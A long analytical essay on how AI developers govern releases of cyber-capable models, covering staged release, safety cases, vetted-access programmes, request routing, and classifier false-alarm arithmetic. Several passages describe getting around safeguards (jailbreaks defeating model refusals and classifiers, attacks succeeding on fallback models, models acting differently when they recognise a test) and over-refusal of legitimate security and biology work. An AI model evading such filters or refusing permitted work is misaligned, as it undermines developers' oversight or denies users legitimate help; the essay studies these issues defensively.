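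In OpenAI's defense, it had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and it set no date for giving everyone the advanced cyber functions. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at some commercial cost. These decisions show that OpenAI will sometimes stop before a launch, but customers and defenders can't learn from them what would lead it to halt the next stage of a release already under way.

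A stopping rule can be simple. A developer might announce that it will widen access after 30 days unless testers find a jailbreak that works across its cyber filters, in which case a named executive must hold the next stage until that jailbreak no longer works. The rule can't cover every danger, so the company should remain free to stop for other reasons. It is useful mainly because employees and outsiders could point to it when a launch date is close.

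The timing of OpenAI's November releases made this problem more visible. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* notes that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 on open sale two weeks after limiting a model of comparable cyber ability, GPT-6 Cyber, to vetted teams. It concludes that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as their defenders. That is a prudent assumption for a bank, but it overstates what GPT-6.2 offers attackers, since the model's default filters block much of what GPT-6 Cyber will do. If an attacker gets around those filters, though, defenders will have had exclusive access for only two weeks.

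A developer that holds back a model might lose customers to rivals without preventing anything. ARI notes that Anthropic's chief science officer attributed Mythos' cyber skill to general improvement, not special training, so any company making similar progress should expect similar skill. Still, the Mythos example suggests that even a short lead is worth having if defenders use it well, and a rival that sells the capability behind working filters does not end the lead completely. But a company can shorten its own lead by widening access, because each new customer is another opportunity for distillation. thezvi reports that OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation for GPT-6.2.

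A developer cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights, so it has to learn whatever it hopes to learn before then. It can first offer the model through its own servers and watch what people do with it. A commenter on *Staged release* had roughly this in mind in arguing that staging rules out publishing weights immediately. If OpenAI had discovered a problem with GPT-2 in September, it could have cancelled the November release but not retrieved the three smaller versions that people already had. Publishing weights therefore needs stronger evidence than a release the company can reverse. One developer's schedule also cannot delay another company's open model.

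### What tests before release miss

Even a developer with good stopping rules has to rely on tests, and a model can become more capable after testing ends without any change to its weights. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three main sources of such improvement.

Inference gain comes from giving a model more computing power while it works, so that it can reason for longer or make many attempts. Goemans and colleagues cite Qwen3-4B, a small open model that used a new inference technique to match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. A developer's test therefore shows only what the model can do with the computing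 power the developer used. Inference gain can also reduce the open-weight lag, because someone with a weaker open model can use more computing power to run it.

Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, detailed instructions or teams of agents. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of this kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Once someone publishes the design for such a system, others can copy it cheaply.

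Asset gain comes from things the testers did not have, including classified data, secret expertise and specialised equipment. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research finding that specialised data can sometimes improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation. They concede that asset gain is hard to measure because owners rarely share such assets.

Wide use can also produce effects that tests of a single model won't show. If many firms rely on the same model, they share its faults, and agents trading with one another could turn a small error into a large one. OpenAI put Astra to a new use within a month of launch. On September 29 it added an appendix to Astra's system card for "dots", always-on agents that run on the model.

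One objection is that the underlying model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and most other impressive systems used models at or near the frontier, so testing those models remains the best single check. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this and want to add to model testing, not replace it. But they argue that as cheaper models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability even if the most advanced models do not. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in sharing responsibility with the firms that build on its models, but their examples do not depend on that interest.

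Their most useful proposal is that developers estimate what an attacker with a given budget, level of skill and amount of time could get out of a model, since no one can establish everything it might ever do. Developers would repeat the exercise after release whenever someone finds a better technique. An approval would then cover the techniques known when it was given, and a large enough advance would require a new decision.

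A recent British test shows that budget and setting matter. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network, and GPT-6.2 Astra obtained the administrator's encrypted password in all 12 attempts, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays a report in The Guardian. The fastest attempt took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, on sale since September, also succeeded every time, though more slowly.

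The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the result does not measure what an ordinary customer can do. The network was also simpler than a real one and had no security team watching for intruders. But the institute believes its results are more likely to understate the models' abilities than to exaggerate them, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the simulated network was probably better protected than many real ones. The test can now separate the two models only by time and cost, not by whether they succeed, although the institute had expected its defences to hold for months.

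### The argument for safety cases

ARI proposes safety cases to address the weaknesses of company-run release decisions. OpenAI has so far treated safety cases as an aspiration. The developer would state its claim, the evidence for it, the assumptions behind it and what remains unknown, and independent reviewers would examine the argument before release. ARI praises Anthropic's restraint over Mythos but points out that little would reliably compel the next developer to do the same.

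A safety case could improve on a system card by making the company connect its results. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of the test jailbreaks, and OpenAI relies on other safeguards to catch the 8.5% that got through the model itself. If the classifiers caught 90% of those (an invented figure), 0.85% of attempts would succeed, or about 1 in 118. An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would then have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once.

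The developer would therefore need to show that it blocks suspicious accounts well before the hundredth attempt. It would also need to test whether one trick can defeat both the model and the classifiers, because multiplying the two rates would then understate the risk. OpenAI tests Astra against repeated attacks and monitors accounts for misuse, so it has some of the necessary evidence. To make a safety case, it would have to combine that evidence into an estimate of the risk to outsiders and state how much of that risk is acceptable.

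ARI takes the idea from aviation and energy, but the comparison is imperfect. Engineers in those industries have decades of failures to study, while frontier models change every few months and can behave differently when they recognise a test. A developer could write a persuasive document based on a poor test. Independent reviewers would help only if they could run their own tests and publish an unfavourable conclusion.

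ARI also accepts that safety cases apply only to decisions a developer makes. A safety case could govern a company's choice to publish its own weights, but it would not stop others from learning the same methods from published research or copying a model by distillation.

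## Giving selected partners access first

Anthropic and OpenAI both let some outsiders use their models' cyber abilities more fully than the public can. Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to sell to everyone, so it began by inviting institutions it had chosen. OpenAI began by asking applicants to prove their identity. Each company has since adopted parts of the other's approach, and both now run a broad tier for many applicants and a narrow one for a few organisations.

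### Project Glasswing and the programmes that followed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 launch partners: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Partners were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the computing.

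On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could cause a catastrophe. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access.

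Since October 6, security teams have been able to apply for access to Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access, all of which include Mythos 5.2 but with different filters.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
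| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic reviews every application for the Specialized tier with the US government. It is moving Glasswing's existing members into that tier. This seems generous, because Anthropic tells new applicants that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify them and that Defense suits most operators.

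Individuals must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, holds the images under rules that Anthropic sets, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Organisations vouch for their own security measures, though Anthropic's software enforces some of them, such as short-lived keys for programs that connect to the model. The Red Team tier also requires background checks on staff and devices that the organisation controls. A firm that tests other companies' security must show evidence of its competence. An accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw is enough on its own. A smaller firm with neither needs four things: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted report or client reference.

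Approved users may work on their own organisation's code and systems. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and attacks that knock a service offline. Users need separate approval to work for clients, and those clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious user can steer a model toward an attack, but someone who receives only a patch or an alert has much less to misuse.

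Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applies to these partners by default, and people review the prompts and answers that its automated systems flag. This is a demanding condition for a security team, whose prompts may describe vulnerabilities it has not yet fixed. Under an early application form, the *Cyber Use Case*, Anthropic rejected organisations that had arranged for it to keep none of their data. It now admits some of them for internal work, and is preparing a system that would store the records in the customer's own cloud account and run automated checks there.

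Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anyone it turns down may reapply after seven days, but the rules don't provide for outside review of a refusal. Partners can also lose access without breaking any policy. After the government's order of June 12, Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations" that officials had approved, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

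Biologists need a separate approval because the cyber programme leaves the biology filters on. Anthropic set up a life sciences programme with the US government, and when it released Fable 5.1 it expected to open enrolment soon. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* later reported the programme's first participants, while other biologists and chemists were still limited to the company's weaker Opus models. Life scientists can now apply to use Mythos 5.2.

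### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, two months before Glasswing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) argues that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may come from a programmer or a thief, so OpenAI had to consider who was asking. Applicants went through an automated identity check, and those who wanted more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Follows Anthropic in Limiting Access to Its Cyber-Focused Model* reports that by April OpenAI was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and wanted strong identity checks to replace arbitrary decisions about access.

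OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a publicly known flaw in React, a tool for building websites. GPT-5.5 refused to write an attack for an ordinary user. For a user with Trusted Access, it wrote one and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to aim the attack at a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group under stronger checks, also built a tool for the live target.

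OpenAI launched Daybreak, the successor to that programme, in May and added its two tiers, Blue and Red, on August 10. It currently accepts individual adults for Blue but, with rare exceptions, only organisations for Red. It weighs an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. That last factor probably favours firms with many customers. Buying a contract does not guarantee entry, and people in some regions can't join.

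An individual needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. OpenAI does not accept a passkey stored on a phone. Organisations go through a separate process. To use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most specialised model, they need a further approval and must connect from network addresses that OpenAI has listed in advance.

Daybreak users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They can't pass the access on to their customers, for whom OpenAI has a separate partner programme. OpenAI monitors use, and its filters can block a request or send it to another model, even in Red. OpenAI's data requirements are lighter than Anthropic's. Joining Daybreak does not change a user's retention settings, although an organisation that keeps no data with OpenAI must set up an extra safety process before using GPT-6 Cyber.

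An individual who turns off the required account security may lose approval and must then verify again, with no guarantee of regaining access. OpenAI also removed some Blue users after a fault in its verification process. It apologised but made them reapply under the current requirements. Its support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

### How the two approaches have converged

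Anthropic and OpenAI moved toward each other's approaches. Anthropic published conditions and began accepting applications from individuals, while OpenAI made its top level of access harder to get. In August, OpenAI offered Blue and Red to approved "individuals and organizations", but individuals can no longer apply for Red.

For an independent researcher, Anthropic's programme is now the more open of the two, at least on paper. Someone with Defense access can use Mythos 5.2 with reduced cyber filters. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 models keep their standard filters unless the user's organisation has Red. OpenAI had planned to give vetted defenders more of Astra's cyber abilities through Blue, and says it is still working on this.

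The difference between Blue and Red is large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI intends Blue for milder work, where it may help much more, but a defender who needs to prove that a serious flaw is exploitable will get little from it.

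These percentages measure what the models did when asked, which can be much less than they are able to do. Blue removes the system-level filters around GPT-5.6 Sol and relies on the model's own refusals to block the most dangerous requests. A Blue user who found prompts that got around those refusals would face fewer remaining barriers than an ordinary customer who did the same.

### Flaws found, confirmed and repaired

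A model can report a flaw that does not exist, or one that nobody can exploit. The software's maintainers have to confirm the report, write a fix and persuade users to install it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish many more figures on flaws found than on flaws confirmed or fixed.

| Search | Found | Confirmed by maintainers | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own scans, to April 7 | "Thousands", high severity | No total given | No total given; three published cases patched |
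| Glasswing partners, to June 2 | More than 10,000, high or critical severity | No total given | No total given |
| OpenAI: V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | At least 1, listed publicly | At least 1 |
| OpenAI: a mobile operating system | At least 5 | No total given | Under way in August |
| OpenAI: a database | 3, critical | No total given | Under way in August |
| OpenAI: an operating system's kernel | More than 400 | No total given | Under way in August |

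The figure of 10,000 comes from partners, as reported by Anthropic. In its June announcement, Anthropic does not explain who rated the severity, or whether a flaw in shared software was counted twice if two partners found it. If the total is right, about 50 partners found an average of 200 serious flaws each in the eight weeks after the launch, or 25 a week. Some had started earlier, and a few large companies may account for most of the total. Even so, few software teams could check and repair 25 serious flaws every week, and Anthropic considers verification, disclosure and patching the bottleneck.

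Outsiders can check some of the individual cases. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) found the patch, which OpenBSD had published on March 25, and traced the surrounding code back 27 years. For many flaws still awaiting repair, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it already had them in April.

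OpenAI's best-documented case is in V8. OpenAI researchers confirmed two flaws that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found and reported them to Google, which fixed one and gave it a public identifier, CVE-2026-15903. This is stronger evidence than the 400 kernel flaws, because Google had no reason to patch a flaw that wasn't real.

Anthropic also writes, in a passage Willison quotes, that Firefox 148 patched all the flaws an earlier Claude model had found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. A count from Mozilla would deserve more weight than Anthropic's claim, because Mozilla has to repair the browser.

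In the same passage, Anthropic shows that finding a flaw does not guarantee being able to exploit it. The earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned those Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks. The same number of discovered flaws can therefore pose quite different risks depending on which model an attacker has.

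Other maintainers have described the quality of AI-written reports in general, without saying which came from Glasswing. Greg Kroah-Hartman, of the Linux kernel, said such reports used to be obviously wrong, but that this changed within about a month. "All open source projects have real reports that are made with AI," he said. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, called many of them really good but was spending hours a day on them. These comments make the large totals more believable. They also suggest that a partner who finds flaws without fixing them leaves work for others.

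### What partners gain, and what they owe

Partners learn early what the next generation of models can do, which helps them sell products as well as defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, and that model access had become a source of advantage in the security business, alongside talent and data. Some companies advertise membership itself. Elisity, a network security company, announced that it was the first vendor of its type to disclose a place in Anthropic's verification programme. Escape, which sells security testing, joined Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes in one month and publicised both.

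Selective access also benefits developers, who Axios notes can make money from hacking tools while keeping those tools away from criminals. Anthropic's free credits were to cover substantial use during the preview, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Mythos 5.2 now starts at $8 and $40, about two-thirds less, so price is less of a barrier for small teams that get approved.

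Partners also supply much of the public evidence that the programmes work. When OpenAI described Trusted Access in May, it published endorsements from Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk. Intel wrote mostly about what it looked forward to doing. In OpenAI's August announcement, an executive at SpecterOps, a security firm, said GPT-5.6-Cyber had taken less than a day to solve problems that earlier models had failed to solve over several weeks. He may well be right, but OpenAI chose whom to quote and can decide whether his firm keeps its access.

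Neither company appears to have punished a partner for criticism. A partner might still hold back criticism, as METR acknowledged it had been tempted to do when drafting its report on OpenAI. The pressure grows once a partner builds the model into a product it sells. Anthropic is encouraging security companies to do that with Mythos, and a company whose product depends on the model could lose customers if it lost access.

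Developers that listen mainly to their partners are also likely to hear more reasons to loosen their filters than to tighten them. Defenders notice every refusal because it interrupts their work, but they have no comparable way to notice when a looser model helps an attacker elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates. In response to researchers' complaints about GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI trained a successor that completed 95.0% of the advanced requests in its test, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

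Partners can themselves control who gets access. A security firm approved for client work decides which clients to serve, and one of its officers must sign off on the service. Other intermediaries have a much smaller role. The coding tool Cursor lets customers approved by Anthropic switch on reduced filters for some Claude models, but Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* states that the company is not a party to the programme and sets none of its terms, so customers who object to the terms have to take the matter up with Anthropic.

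### Who should be protected first

Restricting access makes sense if attackers could use the same skills, and independent evidence suggests they could. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. Willison, who was not a partner, noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but still thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

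The risk also grows with the size of the group. Suppose each approved account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen or misused in a year (an invented figure). With 50 accounts, the chance that at least one is stolen or misused is about 5%. With 200 it is 18%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. Real accounts are not equally risky, and tiers limit what an intruder can do with most of them. But a programme with thousands of members has to assume that someone hostile will get in, so it can't safely give every member its strongest tools.

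This supports keeping the list short, but most of the critics' complaints are about who is on it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as limiting Mythos to a few major technology companies, but that description omits the 40 or more other organisations on the list. Microsoft and Apple were natural first choices because so many people use their software.

The choice of JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, is harder to justify on those grounds. Within days, the US Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of most of the country's largest banks, including Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, to warn them about the model, according to Security Boulevard. Some of those banks may have been among the unnamed organisations, but the public had no way to tell.

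Smaller countries have a similar complaint. Counting the people an attack could affect is a sensible way to choose among software makers, but it puts organisations that run services at a disadvantage. An attack on a hospital network in a country of five million could not affect anywhere near 100 million people, however severe it was. Anthropic did not make that number a strict requirement, and it planned to extend the programme to more countries. Such a network would also benefit from repairs to the software it buys, but repairs to its own configuration and custom code would have to wait.

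Open-source maintainers got help early, but mostly as model credits, when their main shortage is people's time. Anthropic gave open-source organisations $4 million in cash alongside the $100 million in credits. Credits let a project use the model to find flaws and draft patches, but people still have to read the reports and approve the changes. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source security, again in credits, with patching as one of its priorities. Individual maintainers can now apply for Defense access too. A paid colleague might help someone in Stenberg's position more than credits or access would.

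Attackers already use AI, so Bradley Smith, a security executive at BeyondTrust, doubts that Glasswing gives defenders any head start. Epoch's finding suggests that the partners did have one for a time, because the tools attackers could get were considerably worse than Mythos at turning flaws into attacks.

RUSI makes a broader objection. It describes the restriction of frontier models as securitisation, a term from security studies for treating an issue as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures and a smaller circle of decision-makers. RUSI expects excluded countries to turn to open models, many of them Chinese, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If RUSI is right, restricting access could leave American developers with less influence over how the rest of the world uses AI. RUSI also worries that attention to frontier models draws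 effort away from basic protections such as secure logins.

The access programmes have changed since RUSI wrote in June. Anthropic now publishes what applicants must prove, and both companies require stronger logins for entry, which promotes some of the basic protections that RUSI feared people would neglect. But the US government helps review applications for Anthropic's most powerful cyber tier and helped design the company's life sciences programme. A foreign power company that wants to test its grid with Mythos may therefore need approval from officials who do not answer to its country's voters.

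RUSI proposes that the industry agree on shared, published criteria for access, starting with a minimum set because standards bodies work slowly. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like this. Such a body could hear appeals, check that the companies apply their criteria evenly and publish how many applicants they turn down in each country, all without giving the model to anyone else.

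## Sending users and requests to different models

Admission to an access programme settles what a customer may generally do, but the developer still has to handle each request. Automated systems select which model answers a message to Claude or ChatGPT, and sometimes it isn't the model the customer picked.

### From request to answer

The system first checks account information, such as the user's plan, whether the company has verified them, and whether their earlier requests were flagged. A classifier then checks the content of the request for signs of danger. Depending on the result, the system lets the chosen model answer, refuses the request, or passes it to another model.

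The classifier may read much more than the user typed. Anthropic checks everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results, so an uploaded document can cause a switch, according to its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The checks continue while the model writes. If a classifier stops Fable partway through an answer, a weaker model can carry on from the partial text, according to Bricken, Murag and Grace's guide for programmers, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026).

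Developers route requests to save money and time, to prevent harm, or to give different people different levels of service. A simple question doesn't need the largest model. A request for attack code may be too dangerous to send to a model that excels at writing it. Paying or verified customers may get a model that others can't use. The purpose affects how much choice users should have. They can reasonably ask for a slower, more expensive answer, but a safety rule won't work if anyone can switch it off.

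### ChatGPT's routers

OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The router sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model that reasoned before answering. Users could influence the choice by asking the system to think hard.

The following month OpenAI was testing a router with a different purpose. The Decoder's *ChatGPT quietly switches to a stricter language model* reports that the router moved messages on "sensitive or emotional topics" to a more restrictive model. OpenAI had first presented this as a safeguard for people in acute distress, but an outside review found that harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own persona also triggered it. Some users found this patronising. The router switched models one message at a time, and ChatGPT disclosed the switch only if the user asked, so someone might notice a change in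 tone without learning that a different model had replied.

By October 2026, the model a ChatGPT user got depended on their plan and settings. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Gets GPT-6 And Intelligent UI For Interactive Answers* reports that "GPT-6" in ChatGPT's chat mode means GPT-6 Sol for most paying users and GPT-6 Luna for people on the Free and Go plans. Luna is less capable, according to Engadget's *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*. The highest thinking level, Pro, runs on GPT-6 Astra. People who all believe they are using GPT-6 may therefore be using different models. Neither article mentions the router for emotional conversations, so it is unclear whether it still works as it did in 2025.

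### GPT-5.3-Codex and whole accounts

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes two layers of protection for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials. It also used classifiers to look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with less cyber ability.

In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a blog post for developers, Vaughan explains that after repeated flags OpenAI could reroute everything a user sent to another model, including work unrelated to security. The user could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, which required an identity check, or by waiting for the restriction to end. OpenAI acknowledged that the programme might not suit everyone, and planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases.

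A rule that applies to whole accounts can catch honest people simply because they use the product a lot. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, a programmer who sends 200 a day has a 63% chance of at least one flag that day (1 − 0.995^200). This calculation assumes false alarms are independent, but in practice they cluster around certain kinds of work, so some programmers would get none and others would get them constantly. But account-level checks can catch attacks spread over many requests, which checks on individual requests may miss.

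### Fable, Mythos and the Opus models

Fable and Mythos share a model, and Anthropic relies on routing to keep Fable's customers from using that model's most dangerous abilities. At launch, the only substitute model was Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic now chooses the substitute by subject. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests go to the newer Opus 5.

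Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains the difference. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable at the long biological research projects that worry it most, so it lets Opus 5 answer biology questions under existing safeguards. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 is capable enough to have its own fallback, Opus 4.8. Risky biology requests to the more capable Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5. If the fallback model's safeguards also block a request, the user gets no answer. Neither Opus 5 nor Opus 5.5 has a fallback for attempts to extract its internal reasoning, which could help someone copy the model.

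After Fable 5 returned to sale in July, Anthropic described the four classes of request that its cybersecurity classifiers try to distinguish.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, block a large share |
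| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The large share of low-risk requests that Fable 5 blocked was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls this a safety margin, and made Fable 5's much larger than any earlier model's.

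Anthropic aimed to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, so the same rule permits more as those models improve. The company has since relaxed its restrictions on this work. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports that customers could use the September version to discover vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them.

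### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Let *p* be the share of all requests that are harmful, *t* the detection rate, meaning the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, and *f* the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless requests that it flags. The share of flagged requests that are harmful is then:

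*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

As an invented example, suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, so *p* is 0.0001. The classifier detects 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 990 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones.

- The classifier flags 990 harmful requests and misses 10.
- It also flags 49,995 of the 9,999,000 harmless requests.
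- In total it flags 50,985 requests, and 990 of them, or about 2%, are harmful.

Catching more of the harmful requests would barely change this. Even if a classifier caught all 1,000, 98% of the requests it flagged would still be harmless. Reducing false alarms would help much more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, about 17% of flagged requests would be harmful. The rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of them to be harmful.

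A flag is therefore weak evidence that someone means harm. It may justify giving that person a more cautious answer, but rarely a ban.

*p* is hard to know because a company can count only the harmful requests it recognises. *p* also varies by subject, so a flag on a request for ransomware deserves more weight than one on a question about a medical test.

### What fallback saves

If the service in the example refuses everything it flags, 49,995 harmless requests go unanswered. If it instead sends flagged requests to a weaker model that handles 80% of the harmless ones well enough (another invented figure), about 10,000 harmless requests fail.

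Fallback makes a wide safety margin easier to justify. Suppose a stricter setting raises detection from 95% to 99%, but also raises false alarms from 0.1% to 0.5%. The service catches 40 more harmful requests and wrongly flags about 40,000 more harmless ones, or 1,000 for each extra catch. If the service refuses flagged requests, those 1,000 people get no answer. With fallback, about 800 of them get an adequate answer and 200 don't. Whether even 200 is acceptable depends on what the harmful request could have done. It might be acceptable for stopping a biological weapon but not for stopping a minor website attack.

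In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic similarly argues that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds that waiting for a much more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Biologists could keep using Opus, while programmers got Fable sooner.

The weaker model also receives the 990 harmful requests, so it needs good safeguards too. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), notes that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. An attacker could have chosen that Opus model in the first place, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Fallback keeps Fable's extra abilities from the attacker, but it doesn't prevent the harm that Opus can already do.

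### What identity checks add

OpenAI started Trusted Access because a defender and a thief can send the same request. Anthropic likewise accepts that the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A classifier can't identify either from the request alone, however well the company trains it.

Suppose verified security staff account for 30,000 of the 49,995 false alarms in the example, but only 10 of the 1,000 harmful requests. If the company exempts them from the classifier, false alarms fall by 60%, and the harmful share of the remaining flagged requests rises from about 2% to nearly 5%. But about 20 harmful requests now get through instead of 10, and the extra ones go to a model with its full abilities, so the company still needs to monitor verified users. Because it knows who they are, it can hold them responsible much more easily than someone who can open a new account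 after every ban.

Developers can also judge accounts without asking for identity documents. Anthropic says it is factoring "a range of account trust signals" into its safeguards for the Opus models, but does not list them. This could spare many regular customers an identity check. However, a customer may not know about a poor trust signal, whereas an applicant for verification can read the conditions and try to meet them.

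### Published rates and users' complaints

Anthropic has published several figures about Fable's safeguards, but they measure different things.

| Version | Anthropic's figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | Under 5% | Sessions in which the safeguards trigger | Anthropic |
| Fable 5, August | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks, after a new classifier | Anthropic |
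| Fable 5.1, September | 60% fewer | False alarms in cybersecurity | ITPro |
| Fable 5.2, November | About 55% fewer | Blocked requests, compared with Fable 5.1 | Help Net Security |

The November reduction was about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. OpenAI was vaguer about GPT-5.3-Codex, expecting its measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic".

None of these figures gives *f*, the share of harmless requests that a classifier flags. A rate per session can be much higher than the rate per request. If each session contains 20 requests and the classifier flags 0.25% of requests at random, about 4.9% of sessions will include at least one flag. The later figures are reductions from a starting rate that Anthropic did not give.

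False alarms can also fall because the developer has loosened its rules, even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic attributed part of the September improvement to allowing customers to look for vulnerabilities. The classifier may have been identifying those requests correctly under a rule that Anthropic later decided was too strict.

The number of false alarms also depends on how they are defined. In August, Anthropic defined false positives as cases in which the classifier fires on content outside its intended scope. That scope includes professional virology and drug design because the same methods could produce a weapon. If a vaccine researcher's harmless request sets off the classifier, it may therefore not count as a false alarm under Anthropic's definition, but the formula above would count it as one.

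Complaints give a better idea of who is affected, though not of how many. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards in June with standard cancer terminology. The August update was supposed to help with everyday health questions and clinical work, but Anthropic still advised against using Fable for professional biology research. Researchers in that field can learn little from an average across all customers.

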